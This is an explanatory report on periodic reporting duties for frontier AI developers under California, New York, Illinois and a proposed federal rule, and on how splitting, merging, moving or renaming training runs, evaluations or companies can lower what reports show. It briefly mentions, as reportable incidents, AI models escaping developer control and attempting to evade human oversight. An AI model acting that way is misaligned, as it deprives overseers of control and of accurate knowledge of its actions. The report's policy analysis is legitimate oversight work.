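# Whether reorganising projects or entity definitions can defeat periodic reporting of AI training and evaluation

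## What must AI developers report, and about which units?

Periodic reporting rules require companies that build advanced AI systems to tell a public authority, at regular intervals, what they train, how much computing power they use or how they test the results. California has required a limited version of this since January 2026. New York and Illinois follow in January 2027, and the US federal government proposed a more detailed scheme in 2024. Each duty applies to a reporting unit, such as a company, a model or a single training run, and most duties apply only above a certain size, called the reporting threshold.

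These units have no natural boundaries. A company can set up a subsidiary, and engineers can stop a training run and restart it under a new name, or use last year's model as the first stage of this year's. Such changes can raise or lower the number of units in a report even though the work may be the same. How much this matters depends on what the rules require developers to report.

### Training, evaluation and computing power

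The AI models these rules address are very large sets of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training adjusts those numbers. Developers usually begin with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text or other data from a broad collection. They then use fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to shape how it answers and what tasks it can carry out. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, proposed defining training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power" (Federal Register, 2024), which covers all of these stages.

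Evaluation means testing a model to find out what it can do and how it behaves. Some evaluations are fixed sets of questions with known answers, while others give the model tools and a long task. In red-teaming, the testers act as adversaries and look for flaws. The American state laws deal mainly with assessments of "catastrophic risk", roughly the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

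Regulators measure the size of a training effort by its training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that count as used to produce a model. A FLOP is one arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. California, New York and Illinois all set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and BIS proposed the same figure. A cluster (a set of networked AI chips) with a theoretical top speed of 10²⁰ operations a second would take a million seconds at that speed, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the threshold. Real clusters run below their top speed, so they take longer.

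Developers can estimate the total without counting every step. For a text model that uses all its parameters (its weights, in effect) on every token, or fragment of a word, a common approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. As a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. The training procedure then works backwards to correct the weights, which takes about two more of each. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold.

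That result depends on counting each multiply-and-add as two operations. BIS wrote this rule into its proposal and called it the industry's usual practice. Counting each as one operation would put the same training run at 0.6 × 10²⁶, under the threshold. The three state laws give the number 10²⁶ but no counting rule.

### What a regular report is for

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53. According to its opening findings, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature acted because the large developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the problem as an evidence dilemma, in which lawmakers may lock in bad policy if they act early or leave the public exposed if they wait. Regular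 disclosure is meant to produce the evidence in the meantime. BIS instead wanted to know how many American companies were building very large models, and how secure and reliable those models were, so that it could judge whether the defence industry could depend on them.

Other kinds of report serve some of the same purposes. Developers file a one-off notification after an event such as a model crossing a threshold or being released, and an incident report after harm or a specified kind of failure. California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

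A periodic report is due on a set date, whatever has happened since the last one. An authority can therefore compare quarters to look for a trend, and it can also learn something from an empty report. Under an event-based duty, silence may mean that nothing happened or that the developer decided the event did not count. A company that must write "nothing to report" every quarter makes a statement it may later have to answer for. Both advantages shrink if the company and the authority define the units differently, or if the units change between reports.

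### The duties in December 2026

The state duties below come from SB 53, from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). These duties apply to a "large frontier developer", meaning, in short, one that has trained a model above the compute threshold and belongs to a group with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

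| Duty | Recipient | Interval | Unit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53: summaries of risk assessments on internal use of models | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Company reports; evaluation is the subject | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act: the same summaries | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the office accepts | Company reports; evaluation is the subject | From 1 January 2027 |
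| New York RAISE Act: disclosure statement | The same office | Every two years, and on a material change or a transfer of the model | Company | Required from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315: the same summaries | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Company reports; evaluation is the subject | From 1 January 2027 |
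| Illinois SB 315: disclosure statement | The same agency | Every year, and on a material change or a transfer of the model | Company | Required from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315: independent audit | The agency and the Attorney General | Every year | Company | From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later |
| EU AI Act: notification of a model with systemic risk | European Commission | Once, within two weeks | Model | Applies since August 2025 |
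| EU AI Act: technical documentation | EU AI Office and national authorities, on request | No interval; the developer keeps it current | Model | Applies since August 2025 |
| BIS proposal: notice of large training runs and clusters | BIS | Every quarter | Training run; cluster | Proposed September 2024; the order behind it revoked January 2025 |

Of the duties now in force, only California's three-month summary is periodic. The New York and Illinois summaries and the disclosure statements, also periodic, take effect in January, and the Illinois audit follows a year later. The BIS notices would have been periodic too, but neither EU duty is. A provider notifies the Commission once about a model, within two weeks of the model meeting the test for systemic risk or of the provider learning that it will. The provider must also keep technical documentation up to date but hands it over only when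 an authority asks, so EU officials receive no series of reports unless they choose to request one.

Even the three-month summaries are only loosely periodic. In California, a developer can replace the three-month interval with another reasonable schedule just by telling the Office of Emergency Services in writing. In New York, the state's office must agree to a different schedule. The Illinois law also mentions its agency's agreement, but it is unclear whether the agency must agree to the schedule itself or only to updates to it.

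A developer only has to summarise any assessments it has made of the catastrophic risks of using its frontier models inside the company. This summary matters because it is the only scheduled report that covers models kept in-house. All three states require developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model, but a model that stays in-house never triggers one. The summary need not give the amount of training compute, the number of training runs, the chips in use or the number of tests. The statutes also do not provide for a report stating that there were no assessments, so a quarter without a summary could mean that the developer made none.

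The state laws therefore use compute only to help decide who has to report. An official with four consecutive California summaries could not tell from their required contents whether the developer had trained twice as much as the year before. This may change first in New York, where the office can consider further reporting requirements by regulation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes this power as broad. The public will see less than officials do, because all three states exempt the summaries from their public-records laws, and the agencies' required yearly public reports will contain anonymised, aggregated information on incidents.

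The disclosure statements cover the company itself, listing the names under which it does business, its addresses, its contacts and its main owners. New York's amended text sets no separate registration date before 2027. In practice, a developer already active in the state has to file in time for 1 January 2027, because from that day it may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there without a current statement. The same holds in Illinois, where the law, Public Act 104-0538, takes effect on that date according to *IL SB0315* (2026) on the legislative tracker LegiScan.

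Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that no other state requires anything like the Illinois audit. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and receives unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes, along with anything else reasonably necessary. The auditor judges whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and transparency duties, and whether the developer's internal controls work. The law does not expressly require the auditor to count training runs or check a total of chip-hours.

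All three states also require large developers to review their published safety frameworks every year, although the Illinois requirement does not start until 2028. The review does not create a recurring report, because the developer publishes something new only if it makes a material change.

### The quarterly reports that BIS proposed

The BIS proposal is not in force, but it is the only scheme in the table that would have made developers report the scale of their activity on a fixed schedule. It began with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies building "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that could pose serious security risks, and from anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster. BIS first sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had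 identified as building such models or planning to. On 11 September 2024 it published a proposed rule that would replace this one-time survey with regular quarterly reporting, and gave the public a month to comment.

A company would have had to notify BIS if it carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, acquired a cluster above the hardware threshold, or planned to do either in the six months after the notice date. Notices would have been due on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. BIS would then have sent questions about the training work, the security and ownership of the model weights, and the red-teaming results. The company would have had 30 days to answer, and 14 days to correct any incomplete answers.

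Under the proposal, a company that had filed one notice and then had no further activity above the thresholds would also have had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters before it could stop reporting. One large training run would therefore have kept its developer reporting to BIS for close to two years afterwards. Each confirmation would have depended on the company's own view of where one training run ended and the next began.

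BIS expected the burden to be small. It thought between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and estimated that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on reporting. It made these estimates in 2024, when, by its own account, all or virtually all models in use fell below the model threshold.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a law firm's note on chip exports, also describes it as repealed. BIS had relied on the order for its instruction to collect this information and on the Defense Production Act for the power to demand it. The revocation removed the instruction. It is unclear whether BIS ever formally withdrew the proposed rule, but a proposed rule binds nobody until the agency issues a final one, and there is no sign that BIS did. On 16 September 2026, CNA reported that no single federal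 law was aimed specifically at frontier developers and that no system generally required them to report dangerous AI behaviour. This is indirect evidence, because CNA was writing about the disclosure of alarming behaviour rather than training runs, but it would probably have mentioned a working system of quarterly notices.

Congress was considering bills at that point. One would make companies report behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight, but incidents would trigger that duty, so it would not recur on a schedule. On 10 November, Ziosi and her co-authors still described the federal government as grappling with the questions that California had taken up, and offered California's experience as evidence for future federal policy. A federal reporting duty enacted in October is therefore unlikely. One could have been enacted after 10 November, so a reader who relies on the table should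 check the federal position first.

### Five units

Together, the rules and the proposal apply to five kinds of unit. The three states define who must report by company, and the company is also the subject of the disclosure statements and the Illinois audit. The EU duties apply to models, as do the transparency reports that accompany a release. BIS chose the training run and the cluster. The three-month summaries describe evaluations, in the form of risk assessments.

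Governments will change some of these definitions themselves. From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". In doing so, it must consider whether people outside the company can verify who the definitions cover. Developers also change the units, for tax, engineering or ownership reasons that may have nothing to do with reporting. The question here is whether changing the units, deliberately or in the ordinary course of business, can make a periodic report show less than a developer trains and tests, and whether any rule or audit can prevent this.

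## How can redrawing the units change a report when the activity stays the same?

A report with a threshold adds up only the units that are large enough to count. Suppose a developer's work in one period consists of n units with sizes c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ, and call the threshold T. The reported total, R, is then:

R = the sum of every cᵢ that is greater than T

The developer's total, C, is the sum of all the sizes, so the gap between C and R is the work done in units at or below the threshold. Lawmakers accept some gap on purpose. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says thresholds often spare some entities a heavy burden and focus regulators' attention on those that need more scrutiny. It adds that most risks vary continuously, whereas a threshold draws a sharp line. A developer can move work across that line by redrawing units, which means splitting, merging, moving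 or renaming them while the activity stays the same.

### Splitting a training run

BIS proposed a threshold that covers any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. A hypothetical developer spends 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP on training in one quarter.

| How the developer divides the work | Runs above the threshold | Reported total | Share of the actual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run of 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 1 | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 100% |
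| Runs of 1.8, 0.6 and 0.6 × 10²⁶ | 1 | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 60% |
| Four runs of 0.75 × 10²⁶ | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The chips perform the same number of operations in every row. The activity is the same only if the runs also produce the same result together, for instance by training one model in four stages. Training four unrelated models with 0.75 × 10²⁶ operations each would be a different activity, and arguably a less worrying one.

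The wording of the BIS proposal leaves unclear whether a developer could have done this. The text in the Federal Register contains no clause that adds separate runs together. Its phrase "any process" is loose enough that BIS could have argued that four stages of one model were a single process, and a developer could have argued that each stage was a separate one.

The last row is worse for BIS than the percentages suggest. After a notice, BIS's questions had to cover any ongoing or planned training of dual-use foundation models, so a notice about the 1.8 × 10²⁶ run might have led BIS to learn about the two smaller runs too. Four runs of 0.75 × 10²⁶ would have produced no notice, and so no questions, unless the developer had also acquired a large cluster. If the developer still owed BIS a quarterly confirmation after an earlier notice, it could have written, truthfully on its own reading,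 that it had nothing to report.

Under this formula, splitting can never raise the reported total. A unit above the threshold already counts in full, and splitting a unit below it still adds nothing. Splitting can, however, change other figures while leaving the total the same. If a developer splits a run of 3.0 × 10²⁶ into two runs of 1.5 × 10²⁶, the total stays at 3.0 × 10²⁶, but an official who counts runs will count two instead of one.

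Relabelling a small part of a run can remove all of it from the report. A run of 1.05 × 10²⁶ counts in full. If the developer treats the last 0.05 × 10²⁶, less than 5 per cent of the work, as a separate run, the main run is exactly at the threshold. That is not "more than" 10²⁶, so the whole amount drops out of the report.

Each unreported unit holds at most T, so the number of units limits how much training can go unreported. Four unreported runs, for example, can total at most 4.0 × 10²⁶ operations. Election analysts use similar reasoning, which *Problems of Scale and Zoning* (Mennis, 2019) calls the method of bounds. If a candidate wins 10 per cent of the vote in a district with 400 voters, 100 of them white, then at most 40 white voters can have supported that candidate. An official could calculate an upper limit on unreported training in the same way, but would need to know the number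 of small runs, which the BIS notices would not have included.

### Merging evaluations

Merging has the opposite effect on the total. If a developer merges two runs of 0.6 × 10²⁶ into one run of 1.2 × 10²⁶, the reported total rises from zero to 1.2 × 10²⁶, although the developer has trained no more than before. A developer that wanted to report a lower total would have no reason to merge runs, but merging can remove detail from a report.

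Suppose a model fails three of a developer's twelve evaluations, and the developer then describes all twelve as one testing programme with one overall result. If the developer regards nine passes as good enough, the report may give the result simply as a pass and omit the three failures. This can happen even though no threshold applies.

A report that gave the pass rate, 75 per cent, would be better but would still not identify which three of the twelve tests failed, and there are 220 possible combinations. Three failures in tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons would matter far more than three scattered among minor tests. The rate could stay at 75 per cent in the next quarter while a completely different set of tests failed. Under the state laws, a developer could probably merge its results like this in a summary and still comply.

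### Moving and renaming

If a rule assigns each run to the quarter in which it finishes, a developer can shift reported work between quarters by changing when a run ends. For example, a developer that finishes one run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ in March and another in June reports 1.5 × 10²⁶ for each quarter. If the first run finishes in early April instead, the developer reports nothing for the first quarter and 3.0 × 10²⁶ for the second. The half-year total is unchanged, but anyone comparing the quarters would see a surge.

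A rule that counted only the operations performed within each quarter could miss a large run that spanned two quarters. A run of 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations split evenly across the end of March would appear as two pieces of 0.8 × 10²⁶, each below the threshold. BIS seems to have avoided this by applying its threshold to the whole run. Its notices also covered the next six months, which would have made a short delay easier to spot.

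Work can also move to another company. If the developer in the first example has another company carry out 0.9 × 10²⁶ of its training, its own total falls to 2.1 × 10²⁶ and neither company reports the rest. If the other company takes on 1.2 × 10²⁶ instead, both companies report and their totals still add up to 3.0 × 10²⁶, although the developer's own reported total falls by 40 per cent. If the rule didn't cover the other company, that 1.2 × 10²⁶ would also go unreported.

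Renaming a project can hide its growth even when the report includes all of its compute. Suppose a project that used 2.0 × 10²⁶ closes at the end of one quarter and a successor that uses 2.4 × 10²⁶ opens at the start of the next. Both are above the threshold, and the company's total correctly rises by 20 per cent, but the list of projects shows one project ending and another beginning. An official could guess that the two were connected if the company had only one project at a time. If it had ten, with several closing and opening at once, the official would struggle to tell which had grown and whether last quarter's test results still applied to any of them.

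The BIS proposal defined a company to include its legal successor, so a developer could not have shed its reporting history by becoming a new legal entity. The proposal had no equivalent provision for training runs or models.

### The modifiable areal unit problem

Statisticians and geographers call the general form of this effect the modifiable areal unit problem, where an areal unit is a piece of territory such as a county or a census tract. Many of these units have artificial boundaries, and redrawing them produces different statistics for the same population. Wong (2004), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)*, traces the problem to work by Gehlke and Biehl in 1934, although the name dates from a 1979 study by Openshaw and Taylor.

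Wong divides the problem into two effects. The scale effect comes from merging small units into fewer large ones or splitting large ones up, as a report on AI training might do with its own units. The zoning effect comes from shifting the boundaries while the number of units stays roughly constant, which is similar to moving work between quarters or companies.

His example is Washington, D.C., where 69.2 per cent of residents in the 2000 census data were non-white. Averaging the percentages for each unit gives 72.4 per cent across the city's 188 census tracts, 71.8 per cent across its 433 smaller block groups, and 56.1 per cent across its 27 zip code areas. These averages differ because each one gives a nearly empty unit the same weight as a crowded one. Weighting each unit by its number of residents would give 69.2 per cent however the city was divided.

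Larger units also hide variation. The standard deviation of the non-white share, a measure of how much it differs from place to place, was 0.344 across the block groups and 0.327 across the tracts that contain them. Mennis's maps of south-eastern Pennsylvania show the same effect. By county, the Hispanic share never exceeds 12 per cent, but the tract map shows Hispanic residents concentrated in a few areas, including parts of north-east Philadelphia. An overall result hides the three failed evaluations in the same way.

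Regrouping can also change the correlation between two quantities. In Wong's data, the correlation between the number of white residents and the number of elderly residents rises from 0.28 by block group to 0.32 by tract. Similarly, if an official wanted to know whether developers that train more also fail more tests, the answer could depend on how the developers had grouped their runs and tests.

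Redrawing the units can change some statistics much more than others. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) tested this with a large simulation in *Uncertainty in the effects of the modifiable areal unit problem*. They started with a grid of 1,024 squares and merged neighbouring squares at random into fewer zones, from 896 down to 16, with 1,000 different maps at each of ten levels. They did this for nine patterns of data, ranging from one in which similar values clustered together to one in which neighbours differed sharply. In eight of the nine, the average hardly moved, while the variance (the square of the standard deviation) fell towards zero as the zones grew. In the most strongly clustered pattern, the average also varied noticeably from map to map.

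The stable averages offer little reassurance, because Lee and colleagues merged the squares at random and their procedure favoured compact zones over the contorted shapes that politicians draw to win elections. Someone who chooses the boundaries can change the results much more. *A Fractal Perspective on Scale in Geography* (2015) gives gerrymandering, which can reverse an election result, as an example of the zoning effect. *Designing Zoning Systems for representation of socio-economic data* describes the number of alternative maps for a single set of data as almost infinite.

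Mennis concludes that the problem has no solution, because it arises whenever anyone groups data by area. Geographers can still lay an old map over a new one and estimate what the old figures would have been within the new boundaries, because the land hasn't moved. A list of training runs gives officials no comparable fixed reference unless the developer also records which chips ran each one and when.

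### When a total survives redrawing

Mennis's pessimism does not extend to every figure. A reported total survives redrawing if the rule adds everything up over a set that redrawing cannot alter, and does so before it applies any threshold. The total that such a rule reports is:

R = C if C is greater than T, and nothing otherwise

Splitting or merging units changes their individual sizes but not their sum. In all three rows of the first table, the developer would get a total of 3.0 × 10²⁶, compare it with the threshold once, and report all of it. Banks in the United States similarly add up a customer's cash deposits for the day before deciding whether to report them.

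This works only if the quantity can be added up, as operations can but pass rates can't. The rule must also count each operation only once. If two companies carry out a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations together and each reports all of it, the authority receives a total of 2.4 × 10²⁶.

Choosing which work to add together is harder. A company's total training for a quarter stays the same however its runs are split, but work still drops out of that total if it moves to another company or into the next quarter. A yearly total for the whole corporate group catches many of those moves, but not a transfer to an unrelated contractor or a delay from December to January. A running total with no end date would remove the time boundary.

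The definition of "training" also affects what a report covers. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews existing compute thresholds and finds that all apply to training and none to inference (running a model after it has been trained). A developer that classified some of its work as inference would remove that work from the total. A total defined by hardware, such as all the operations a company's chips performed, would be harder to change this way, but it would include much work unrelated to making new models.

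The condition also assumes that the developer declares everything in the set. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), none of the three jurisdictions it examines has an independent technical means of checking that developers have disclosed the relevant runs. Adding up the work before applying the threshold ensures that work recorded in small units is counted, but any work the developer leaves out will still be missing from the total.

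A more basic objection is that the sum doesn't show how much compute went into any one model. A developer that runs 1,200 experiments of 10²³ operations each reaches 1.2 × 10²⁶ without building anything close to a frontier model. A regulator worried about what a single model can do has good reason to keep the threshold on the model. It could still defeat the four-stage split by adding up all the stages that contributed to that model before applying the threshold, but it would then have to decide what counts as the same model. A regulator that wants to know how fast a company is expanding needs the company's total. A rule could include both a model threshold and a company threshold.

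A total omits detail even if it stays the same when the units are redrawn. A rule would have to require results for each test to keep the three failed evaluations visible.

### Evasion, convenience and accident

Suppose three developers each record four runs of 0.75 × 10²⁶. The first split its training to stay below the threshold. The second trains in four stages so that its engineers can check the model before committing more chips. The third planned a single run, but the hardware failed three times and its software logged each restart as a new run. All three report nothing, because the formula uses only run sizes and the threshold, not intent.

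Compute structuring means deliberately dividing one computing job among accounts, providers or sites so that each part stays below a threshold. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes how a malicious actor could do this by running smaller workloads in parallel with different cloud providers. It argues that newer training methods, which need less communication between sites, make this significantly more feasible, but it is uncertain how likely anyone is to try it.

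Convenience may well be the more common reason. Mennis makes a similar point about geography, where units often reflect what was easy to count or an administrative decision that had little to do with the data's subject. A company likewise creates its project codes, budget lines and software logs for its own purposes, not to measure training for a regulator.

Intent still matters for enforcement. An authority might reasonably fine the developer that split its training on purpose and only ask the other two to correct their records. But a ban on deliberate splitting would leave two of the three reports empty even if everyone obeyed it. An addition rule that applied whatever the reason for the split would correct all three without requiring the authority to prove intent.

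A developer's intent to avoid the threshold may also become apparent over time. Engineers who organise work for their own convenience will merge runs in some quarters and split them in others, so the reported total will sometimes rise and sometimes fall without any change in activity. If a developer is avoiding the threshold, its changes will consistently lower the total. An official could look for that pattern over several years, but would need records of the runs below the threshold.

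## When does a company's legal structure decide who must report?

When a developer moves training to another company, whether the work stays in the report depends on how the law defines a company. California, New York and Illinois each apply a compute test, which identifies the companies that train very large models, and a revenue test, which identifies those with the highest revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as substantially harmonised, and their definitions match almost word for word. The few differences matter when two companies share the work.

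### One person's compute, a whole group's revenue

California's *SB 53*, as reproduced by GovBuddy (2025), defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". The same person must have used, or intend to use, enough computing power on the model to meet the 10²⁶ threshold. In law, "person" usually covers companies as well as individuals.

A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, "together with its affiliates", had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is "a person controlling, controlled by, or under common control with a specified person", directly or through other companies. The revenue test therefore combines the revenues of the whole corporate group, while the compute test applies to a single person.

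A frontier developer that drops below the revenue line no longer has to report periodically, even if it trains as much as before. It must still report critical safety incidents. When it releases a model, it must also publish what the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee calls a high-level transparency report, which gives facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but no summary of any risk assessment. In all three laws, the civil penalties for missing documents apply only to large frontier developers, so the smaller developer also risks less if it publishes nothing.

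### Two companies that train one model

Suppose two subsidiaries of the same parent each use 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations to train one model. The total of 1.6 × 10²⁶ exceeds the 10²⁶ threshold, but neither subsidiary reaches it alone. On a literal reading of SB 53, the result would be a frontier model with no frontier developer, and the parent's revenue would not matter.

A court might well reject that reading. Courts must construe SB 53 liberally to serve its purposes, and the attorney general could argue that the parent initiated the training and used its subsidiaries to carry it out. But the attorney general would have to prove who directed the work, because SB 53 has no rule for adding up compute across a corporate group.

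The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* keeps California's compute test but adds a definition of "person" that includes a joint venture and any "group of persons acting in concert". The two subsidiaries could be such a group, in which case New York would attribute the 1.6 × 10²⁶ to one person. The Illinois General Assembly adopted a nearly identical definition, and its compute test is looser because it does not require the same person to have used the full amount. Neither law is in force yet, so no court has decided how far "acting in concert" extends.

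California and New York cover a person who "has trained" a frontier model, so a company that trained one in 2025 and then stopped is still a frontier developer. Illinois uses the present tense, "trains", so a parent that has handed all its training to a subsidiary could argue that it no longer qualifies there.

### One developer in four forms

A hypothetical parent company has $20 billion in yearly revenue and trains a new model each year with 3.0 × 10²⁶ operations. At first it does the training itself. It then moves the training into a wholly owned subsidiary, later into a joint venture that it owns equally with an unrelated company, and finally into an independent start-up in which it holds 30 per cent. The start-up had no revenue in the previous year. All the companies are American.

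| Who trains the model | Frontier developer under the state laws | Large frontier developer? | Who would have notified BIS of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parent | The parent | Yes | The parent |
| A wholly owned subsidiary | The subsidiary | Yes, because of the parent's revenue | The subsidiary |
| An equal joint venture | The joint venture | Only if an owner controls it, or the owners count as one person with it | The joint venture |
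| An independent start-up | The start-up | Probably not | The start-up |

Using a subsidiary changes little, because the parent controls it and their revenues count together. However, the three-month summaries cover risks from a developer's "internal use of its frontier models", and none of the laws defines internal use. If the parent's staff use a model that the subsidiary trained, the subsidiary could argue that it is not the one using the model, and the parent could argue that the model belongs to the subsidiary. An authority might answer that the parent is a third party, so giving it the model counts as deployment. The subsidiary would then have to publish a transparency report, but that duty does not recur every three months.

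The joint venture is harder to classify because neither owner can outvote the other. An authority could say that the two control it jointly and add both companies' revenues. The owners could say that neither controls it, so only the venture's own revenue counts, and that might be nothing if it supplies the model to them free of charge. The New York and Illinois laws mention joint ventures, so the venture can be a frontier developer, but this doesn't settle whose revenue to add. The "acting in concert" wording may help, since an owner and the venture could together count as one person with at least $20 billion in revenue. If a university in New York joined the venture, it could also be unclear whether the state's exemption for academic research by its accredited colleges and universities applied.

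The start-up does the same training on the same scale, but it probably does not have to file periodic reports, and this could remain true well after its first sales. If it began selling in January 2027 and had earned $500 million by March, it would still not become a large frontier developer until 1 January 2028, because the test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year. Its Illinois audit duty would begin 90 days later, at the end of March 2028.

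New York's original law would probably have covered the start-up. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains that a "large developer" was a company that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent a total of more than $100 million on computing power to train such models. If a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and costs $2 an hour, the start-up's training would take about 208 million chip-hours and cost about $420 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the switch to a revenue test narrowed the group of large developers. The switch brought New York's law closer to California's but removed the test better suited to a start-up that spends heavily before it sells anything.

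California may reconsider its definition of "large frontier developer". The state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year and must recommend how to make this one apply to "well-resourced frontier developers". A company with billions of dollars from investors and no customers fits that description but does not meet the current definition.

### The "covered U.S. person"

The BIS proposal had no revenue test, so the start-up would have had to report its training run. The duty fell on each "covered U.S. person", which meant American citizens and permanent residents, individuals located in the United States, and organisations set up under American law, including their foreign branches. The definition did not add affiliates together, so if the two subsidiaries had trained their model in separate runs of 0.8 × 10²⁶, each could have argued that it had nothing to report.

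A foreign subsidiary, unlike a foreign branch, is a separate company formed under another country's law. The parent could therefore have argued that a run by its French subsidiary fell outside the rule, at least if nobody in the United States helped to conduct it. The three state laws do not limit their coverage by where a company was formed. New York's law, for example, covers frontier models that anyone develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state.

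Two features of the proposal would have made a transfer inside the United States easier to notice. The Federal Register notice would have required companies to report large clusters as well as training runs. If a parent bought a cluster and let the start-up train on it, the parent would have had to report the cluster and the start-up would have had to report the run. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* says each later report also had to include any changes to the information in the last one. A parent that had told BIS about a planned run and then handed it to the start-up would have had to report that change.

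### When a large stake is not control

The start-up escapes the revenue test only if the parent does not control it. None of the state laws defines control, but their definition of an affiliate closely follows the federal Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 405. That rule defines control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through votes, a contract or some other means.

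If courts borrow that meaning, the size of a stake is evidence of control but not proof. An investor with 40 per cent may have little control if someone else holds 51 per cent, or if its shares carry no votes. A holder of 20 per cent who can appoint most of the directors may well be in control.

After OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 per cent of the new company and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation held about 26 per cent. The foundation had the smaller stake but could appoint and remove the directors, so it has the better claim to be in control. OpenAI's own status is the same whoever controls it, because its revenue is far above $500 million. For a start-up with similar owners and no sales, who has control could decide whether any periodic report was due.

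An authority could also try to prove control through contracts. If the parent supplied the start-up's chips, paid its staff and held the right to approve each training run, it would have more power than a 30 per cent stake suggests. Officials would need to see those contracts, but the laws do not require a disclosure statement to include them.

### What the disclosure statements reveal about owners

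New York and Illinois do require some information about ownership. Under the New York State Legislature's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a developer in a privately held group must list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it. It must also list anyone who owned that much in the past five years, including owners of its predecessors. For a publicly traded group, the threshold is 50 per cent. The Illinois rules are the same on these points. An owner with a 30 per cent stake can therefore drop off the list when the group goes public, even if the stake stays the same.

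In its statement, a developer also does not have to name the companies in which it holds shares, only the people and companies that own it. In the example, the parent would not have to list its 30 per cent of the start-up. The start-up's statement would name the parent, but the start-up has to file one only if it is a large frontier developer. If it did not file, officials would lack the ownership record they needed to decide whether it should.

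The two agencies would learn something if the parent sold an existing frontier model to the start-up, because a developer must renew its statement when ownership is transferred. Training a new model at the start-up involves no transfer, so it would not trigger this requirement. It is less clear whether a licence to use and modify the parent's model would count as a transfer. Both agencies can require more information in the statement, so either could close much of this gap by asking developers to list their stakes in other AI companies.

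A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. That is about 0.07 per cent of $500 million, although the larger civil penalties may also apply.

### SpaceX, xAI and Cursor

Companies reorganise for reasons unrelated to reporting. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which develops the Grok models, bought the social network X in March 2025. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect. In August 2026 the news site 9to5Mac reported a new Grok model under the name SpaceXAI.

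Outside estimates put the training of recent Grok models above 10²⁶ operations, which would make xAI a frontier developer before its merger with SpaceX. X's revenue probably made it a large frontier developer too. If Musk controlled both xAI and SpaceX before the merger, they were already affiliates, and SpaceX's revenue already counted toward xAI's total.

Who reports afterwards depends on how SpaceX arranged the business. If xAI is still a subsidiary that trains the models, xAI reports as before. If SpaceX has merged xAI into itself, SpaceX reports, at the latest once it begins training its next frontier model. SpaceX's responsibility for xAI's earlier models is less certain. The state laws have no general clause on successors, but ordinary merger law often transfers a company's obligations to the company that absorbs it.

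California should receive summaries in either case, but they might arrive under a new name, and SB 53 does not require the developer to explain how the new name relates to the old one. The New York and Illinois statements would help more, since a developer must list in them every name under which it does business.

SpaceX also bought Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool. OpenAI discussed the purchase in an August 2026 statement, *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*. Suppose, using invented figures, that Cursor had trained one model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and earned $300 million in the previous year. On its own, Cursor would be a frontier developer but not a large one. Under SpaceX's control, it would become a large one because SpaceX's revenue would count too. It would then owe three-month summaries without having trained anything more. If Cursor's model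 had taken only 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations, the purchase would not have made Cursor a frontier developer, whatever SpaceX's revenue.

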